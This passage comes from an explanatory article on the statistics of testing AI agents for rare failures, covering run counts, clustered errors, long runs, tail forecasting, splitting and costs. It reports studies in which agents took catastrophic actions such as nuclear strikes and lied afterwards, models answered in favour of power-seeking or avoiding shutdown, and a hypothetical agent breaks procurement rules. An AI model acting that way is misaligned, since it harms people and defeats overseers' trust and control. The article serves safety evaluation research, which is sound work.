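| 20% and 60% | 23 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 |

*Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates, with slightly rounded values, that a study needs 433 patients per group to detect a difference between repeat-operation rates of 5 and 10 percent for broken ankles. With 20 runs per group, the chance of detecting the same difference would be below 10 percent, so a study of that size could easily find no significant effect even if drift doubled the failure rate from 5 to 10 percent.

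Small differences take many runs to detect. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, halving the difference between two averages quadruples the sample needed. Failure rates follow a similar pattern, and distinguishing 7.5 from 10 percent takes about 2,000 runs per group. But if restoring an agent's notes prevented most failures, a few dozen runs could show it.

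Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The engineers could give an agent with its own notes and an agent with restored notes the same offers and late deliveries, then compare their outcomes market by market. This partly cancels out the differences between easy and hard markets. In an example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pairing cuts the variance by a third, but detecting a difference of three percentage points still takes about 969 questions.

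Researchers also have to fix the number of runs in advance or use a method that allows repeated checks. If they test at the 5 percent level after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) makes this point about agents that repeatedly evaluate changes to themselves, and uses tests that remain valid however often the agent looks at the results.

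### What counts as an independent run?

Agents in the same simulated world, like the ten in the Grok town, aren't independent observations. If N agents live in worlds of m agents each, the number of independent agents that would give equally precise information is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same world. The term (m − 1)ρ appears because each agent's outcome overlaps with those of its m − 1 neighbours.

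If the correlation between agents in the same world is 0.5, fifty agents split evenly across five worlds, as in Emergence World, provide as much information as about nine independent agents (50/5.5). Increasing the number of agents to a thousand per world raises this only to about ten, whereas doubling the number of worlds, with ten agents in each, raises it to about 18.

If researchers don't know the correlation, they can use clustered standard errors, which estimate its effect from the data. Miller starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of results from the same cluster:

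SE² = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are two results from the same cluster, such as two agents in one world, and s̄ is the overall average. If both results lie on the same side of the average, the product of their differences from it is positive and the standard error grows. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,030 independent questions.

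This correction needs many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce, so they wouldn't solve the problem for a study with five worlds. A Bayesian model that includes the clusters can give better intervals.

The same problem arises when researchers repeat one scenario many times. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran search agents up to 64 times on each question. They calculated how much of the variation in results came from differences between questions rather than inconsistency on the same question. In GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, this share ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and difficulty. Ten runs of one scenario therefore provide about as much information about scenarios in general as 2.7 runs of different scenarios when the share is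 0.30, and 1.3 when it is 0.77.

For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to use more scenarios and fewer repeats of each. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 400 runs give a 68 percent smaller standard error when split into 100 questions with four runs each than into 10 questions with 40 runs each, if the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. The company should test its purchasing agent in many different markets, with a few repeats in each to measure how consistent it is.

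Those repeats matter because results can vary considerably from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested programming agents in 12 configurations, running each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks. Within a configuration, the highest and lowest overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes randomness from the model's choice of words, didn't eliminate the variation. If the overall score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes nine runs of the full task set per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

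*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a smaller example. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, with an advantage of 0.3 on a single task. If the lead is the average over the five tasks, that one task accounts for all of it, and the other configuration scored slightly higher on average across the remaining four. The author reran every task three times, then combined the repeats into one score per task and configuration. This gave five paired observations; counting the repeats separately would have wrongly given fifteen.

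### Why short runs can't replace long ones

Researchers on a budget may prefer many short runs to a few long ones. Short runs can replace long ones only if the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step, stays constant throughout a run.

Suppose an agent never fails before step 500, then breaks down in 30 percent of runs between steps 500 and 1,000. A company tests it in 1,000 runs of 100 steps and sees no failure. If the company assumes that the risk of failure is the same at every step, these 100,000 clean steps give an upper limit of about 0.003 percent per step, or 3 percent for a run of 1,000 steps, which is a tenth of the true rate. Another million 100-step runs would lower the calculated limit further, but none would reach the steps where the agent fails.

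If each 1,000-step run has a 30 percent chance of failing, ten runs have a 97 percent chance of showing at least one failure (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). They use a tenth as many steps in total as the short runs. But ten runs would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If three failed, the 95 percent Wilson interval would range from 11 to 60 percent.

The sample also shrinks during a long experiment. If 100 runs start and only 20 are still going at step 500, any estimate for later steps rests on those 20. If none of them fails by step 1,000, the upper limit on the failure rate for that period is 14 percent, not the 3 percent that 100 runs without a failure would give. Researchers should plan the sample around the number of runs they expect to last until the step where they suspect failures occur.

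Loading a long history into a fresh agent can save time. Researchers did this when they gave newer models the trading record of GPT-4o mini. But someone must first do a long run to produce the history, and all the agents that receive it form a single cluster.

### Can researchers estimate failures they haven't seen?

When failures are too rare to count, researchers can look at how close an agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with elicitation probabilities, where a query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, the probability is 0.1 percent, even if a single test shows only a refusal.

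Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n it follows

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to more queries. If the purchasing agent's chance of ordering from an uncertified mill exceeds 0.01 percent in one situation in 100 and 0.1 percent in one in 1,000, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by 0.75. The curve then predicts a chance of about 0.6 percent in the worst of 10,000 situations and 2 percent in the worst of 100,000.

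Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases and too low in 34 percent. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under many different system prompts. When no test prompt had pushed the chance of the misaligned answer above 50 percent, forecasts of the highest chance were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

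The method assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the test already includes part of its extreme tail. A threshold at step 500 would break both assumptions if every test situation came from the first 100 steps. The curve can extend the forecast to more situations like those tested, but not to situations later in a run. The engineers could sample situations throughout long runs, but the forecast would still fail if something new began after the last step they sampled.

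Splitting is another approach. Suppose a violation usually happens in three stages: the surcharge the purchasing agent accepts falls below 8 percent, then below 7 percent, and then the agent orders from an uncertified mill. If a run has a 5 percent chance of reaching the first stage, and the same chance of passing from each stage to the next, the overall chance of a violation is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. It would take about 24,000 complete runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure.

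With splitting, the engineers start 200 runs and save the full state of each agent and its market when the surcharge first falls below 8 percent. They expect about ten such states. They start 200 new copies from these, save the roughly ten that fall below 7 percent, and start another 200 from there. Multiplying the three observed shares gives an estimate of the overall rate from 600 partial runs. The standard error would be at least half the estimate, and larger if copies from the same saved state behave alike. But with 600 ordinary runs, there would be a 93 percent chance of seeing no failures.

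Splitting requires that copies can develop differently after the restart. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs usually diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, which suggests that they can. The more serious assumption is that the chosen stages lie on the way to failure. If agents break when their notes reach a certain length, regardless of the surcharge they accept, the engineers will concentrate their copies in the wrong place and may stop the other runs before the notes get that long. Splitting can measure a rare path that the engineers already suspect, but it can easily miss a threshold in something they don't track.

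### How large are published studies?

Among the experiments described so far, those with the longest simulated histories tend to have the fewest runs:

| Study | Length of a run | Runs per condition | Upper limit if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence World | About 15 days | 1 published | 95% |
| CIVA community, mixed values | Up to 100 simulated days | 3 | 63% |
| Programming agents (Saebo and colleagues) | 12 tasks | 10 | 26% |
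| Trading agents under pressure (Arike and colleagues) | 30 steps | 20 | 14% |
| Medical refusals (Jamil and Schmitt) | 3 turns | 500 | 0.6% |

A study with many runs in total can have few for each condition. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, report 14,400 simulations with 12 models. Only 4,800 of these tested whether an agent with a task such as resisting an invasion or ending a pandemic would choose a catastrophic action, such as a nuclear strike. Those simulations covered four scenarios, so each model had 100 runs per scenario. Most models took the catastrophic action in some runs, at rates from 13 to 99 percent.

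A hundred runs are enough to distinguish a rate of 13 percent from one of 99 percent, but not to establish that a model is safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to act in the war scenarios. If that means it took no catastrophic action in 100 runs of a scenario, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues used bootstrap intervals, which would have zero width in this case because every resample would contain only refusals.

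The other 9,600 simulations tested whether agents lied afterwards. Each lasted one round, and several could continue the same earlier run. If 200 of them came from 20 earlier runs, with a correlation of 0.5 between continuations of the same run, they would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

These runs also reveal little about slow drift, because they lasted at most 30 rounds. Agents made 71.8 percent of their catastrophic decisions in the first ten rounds. A constant risk of 11 percent per round would produce the same share, so this figure doesn't show that agents who get through the early rounds are safer. The rates also apply to unusually stressful conditions, since the simulation gave each action a 75 percent chance of a bad outcome.

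### What would a long study cost?

Many of the samples are small because evaluations are expensive. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* reports gains of four and five solved tasks out of 52 on two strong models, and it cites this expense as the reason each result comes from a single run.

A long study would be expensive but feasible. Runs of *Vending-Bench*, the simulated vending machine business, could exceed 20 million tokens. The table assumes 20 million tokens per run and a price between $1 and $10 per million. Actual prices depend on the model and on how much of the repeated context the provider bills at a discount.

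| Aim | Runs | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | 10 | 0.2 billion | $200 to $2,000 |
| 95% chance of seeing a 1% failure | 299 | 6 billion | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| Distinguish 5% from 10% in two groups | 870 | 17 billion | $17,000 to $170,000 |
| The same with five groups | 2,175 | 44 billion | $44,000 to $440,000 |
| 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% failure | 2,995 | 60 billion | $60,000 to $600,000 |

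Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for their 60,000 short runs, enough for almost 1,280 runs of 20 million tokens. They used open models of moderate size, which cost less to run than the most capable commercial ones. The purchasing-agent experiment proposed earlier has a main group and four comparison groups, so the five-group row applies. Repeating it with three models in three environments would multiply the cost by nine, to between about $400,000 and $4 million.

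Simulated societies use more tokens per independent observation than single agents do. If each resident uses 20 million tokens, a town of ten agents uses 200 million but counts as only one run. If 1 percent of towns collapse, a study would need about 60 billion tokens to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a collapse, ten times as many as the same test on single agents.
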